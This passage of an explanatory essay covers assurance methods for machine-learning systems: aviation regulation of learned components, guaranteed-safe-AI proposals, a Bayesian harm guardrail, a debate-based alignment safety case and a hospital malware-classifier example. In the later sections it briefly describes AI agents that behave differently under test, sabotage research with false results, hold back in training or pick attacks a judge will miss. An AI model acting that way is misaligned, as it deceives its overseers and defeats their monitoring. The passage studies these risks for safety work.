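EASA then paid Airbus Protect and two partners to find practical ways to meet the harder objectives. Their two-year project, *MLEAP*, examined speech recognition for air traffic control, the detection of damage on aircraft, and a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its final report, from May 2024, concludes that bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks, which gives some confidence that behaviour seen in testing will persist. For deep networks, the computed bounds were inconclusive, and some measures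 based on the size of a network's weights were negatively correlated with how well it generalized.

The contractors, whose views don't bind the agency, recommend adding statistical tests, simulations, conformal prediction and analysis of individual errors. They also ask what 95% accuracy means to someone who doesn't know how the other 5% of cases are distributed. In damage detection, for instance, it matters whether the system misses shallow dents or lightning strikes.

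For some small problems, Clavière, of Collins Aerospace, describes a stronger method, which splits a network's input space into pieces and uses formal verification to bound the network's error. The bound holds without a confidence level. This method suits networks that approximate a known function of a few bounded inputs, but nobody has such a function for deciding what is "malicious".

### Where the aviation rules stand in 2026

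The objectives in the concept paper are guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. EASA (2026) lists a first formal proposal from November 2025 and a draft third edition of the concept paper from June 2026, which extends the paper to advanced automation. Comments on the proposal closed in March, and as of September the agency had not responded to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to specific areas of aviation.

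The industry is writing its own standard, ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, due on 31 December. The 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It also excludes functions at assurance levels A and B, the two most critical.

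Level C is for functions whose failure would have "major" effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload. For large aircraft, regulators usually tolerate major failures about once in 100,000 flight hours and catastrophic ones about once in a billion. Testing alone could demonstrate the rate for major failures in about 300,000 hours without a failure, but it could not demonstrate the rate for catastrophic ones. Level C sets how rigorously the software must be developed, not a failure rate it must be shown to meet. Even so, capping learned components at Level C limits them to functions for which test evidence can still be useful.

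A hospital can copy this approach by limiting what depends on the classifier. EASA applies a similar principle to software tools. A tool may not need its own approval if somebody checks its output fully and independently, but it does if people rely on the output without checking it.

### Whether advanced AI needs a proof

Aviation's method assumes a limited function and a defined range of operating conditions. A highly capable AI agent may have neither. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, argues that tests can't be enough for such systems, partly because a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently in it. The paper asks for three things instead:

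- **A world model:** a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier:** a procedure that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may concern a limit on the probability of harm.

The hospital's shutdown calculation is a crude version of this. Its table of rates is the world model, "at most one shutdown in 50 years" is the specification, and multiplication is the verifier. Anyone can check the multiplication, so the dispute is mainly about whether the world model and the specification can be good enough.

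Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification that AI systems can't be proved safe against most of the threats that worry people. A proof is about symbols, and at best it covers an approximation of the physical world. Proving that an AI system's advice could not help cause an epidemic would require a model of human biology and behaviour far more detailed than any that exists, along with accurate data about current conditions. Safety is also hard to specify, because nobody has a formal definition of "harm" that covers everything people care about.

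The proposal's defenders reply that a world model need not be complete. It can allow for a range of outcomes where the science is uncertain, and a monitor can switch the system to a safe fallback when events contradict the model. They also propose starting with bounded tasks and narrow specifications, such as keeping a power grid's voltage within limits, where engineers already trust their models. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, published a response to the critics in 2025.

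These replies are convincing for the power grid. But they don't answer most of Dickson's objection for a general assistant that advises millions of people, because its effects depend on what all those people do next. A cautious model of those effects would probably rule out almost everything the assistant could do.

### Bounding the risk of one action at a time

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) addresses part of this difficulty with a guardrail that doesn't require anyone to know the correct world model. The guardrail keeps many hypotheses about the world, updates the probability of each as data arrive, and rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts too much harm.

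A theorem that doesn't require i.i.d. data determines how plausible a hypothesis must be for the guardrail to consider it. If the true hypothesis is in the set and starts with probability p, then with confidence 1 − δ its probability never falls below δp. If p is at least 1% and δ is 5%, the guardrail has to consider every hypothesis with a current probability of 0.05% or more.

| Hypothesis | Current probability | Chance that the action does harm |
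| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| C | 0.1% | 40% |

The guardrail rejects the action because hypothesis C is above the cutoff, which puts the proved limit on the chance of harm at 40%. It does so even though the average chance of harm is about 0.18%, which might seem acceptable. Rejecting the action is sensible if C is true, but very restrictive otherwise. The guarantee also requires a usable definition of harm and a set of hypotheses that includes the true one, with a known minimum starting probability. Nobody can yet calculate the probabilities exactly for a realistic set of hypotheses.

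### Safety cases that tolerate some errors

The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to build a safety case in which an average guarantee would be enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which a second AI system points out flaws in the agent's answers. The case depends on four claims.

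1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors.

Learning theory could support several of these claims. The first needs a guarantee that the agent explored enough strategies in training, because it might otherwise have held back. For the third, the company keeps training the agent on the work it does, so the company doesn't have to assume that this work resembles the original training tasks. Such training can at best keep mistakes rare, so the fourth claim is essential. An agent that is dishonest in one task in a thousand may be acceptable if a thousand small experiments contribute to each decision, but not if one false result can lead the company to release a dangerous model. The paper presents the argument as a sketch and lists the research problems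 that would have to be solved to make it convincing.

The bounds in Lamb et al. (2026) could supply a smaller part of such a case. If an agent attempts something harmful in at most 1% of tasks and a judge misses at most 4% of those attempts, at most 0.04% of tasks end in undetected harm. The 4% has to be measured on this agent's own harmful attempts, though, and an agent that can predict the judge may choose attempts that the judge will miss.

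### The decision for the file classifier

Suppose the hospital has divided its network so that 20% of missed malicious files get opened and 1% of those opened cause a shutdown. It can then tolerate ten missed malicious files a year.

The held-out test is almost enough evidence to rely on the classifier for sorting ordinary files. Its upper limit of 3.4% on the miss rate means at most about seven misses a year, and its upper limit of 1.3% on the false-alarm rate means at most about 50 false alarms a week if the hospital receives 200,000 files a year. The bounds computed from training data add nothing because they were vacuous for 10,000 files. An analyst should still read the classifier's curves, because the company's test would not reveal a fault like the creation-date rule.

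The classifier still needs to be tested on the hospital's own files. One year's 200 malicious files are too few, because six misses would put the upper limit on the miss rate at just under 6%, or almost 12 misses a year. If five similar hospitals pooled 1,000 malicious files and found 30 misses, the limit would be about 4%, or eight misses a year at each hospital. The hospital also needs to know how often its other defences stop the files the classifier misses. If both results are good, it can rely on the classifier for this use.

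The 3.4% limit covers only the kinds of file in the test, so it doesn't apply to new kinds of malware. The company should test the classifier on families of malware that first appeared after it collected its training data. If the classifier missed 10 of 100 such families, the limit for new families would be about 16%. The hospital would then stay within ten misses a year only while new kinds made up less than about one-eighth of its malicious files.

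No theorem limits that share or guarantees that next year's families will be no harder to detect than last year's. The hospital can use the classifier as one of several defences, but it should open unfamiliar files in an isolated system first and watch reports from other hospitals for signs that the share is rising.

None of the evidence is enough to rely on the classifier against an attacker. Attackers can test their files on a copy of the product first, so the hospital should assume that the classifier misses every targeted attack. The robustness certificates limit the failure rate on malicious files to about 9.7%, but only for small changes to each feature. The company would need certificates that cover the edits malware writers actually make, for nearly all malicious files.

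Until then, the hospital's safety against attackers depends on the rest of its network. If two attackers a year each get one malicious file opened, they add 0.02 shutdowns a year, which is the whole tolerable rate. These attacks and ordinary malware together would cause a shutdown about every 30 years. If the hospital halved the share of opened malicious files that spread, to 0.5%, the interval would be about 60 years, even if the classifier stopped no targeted attacks.
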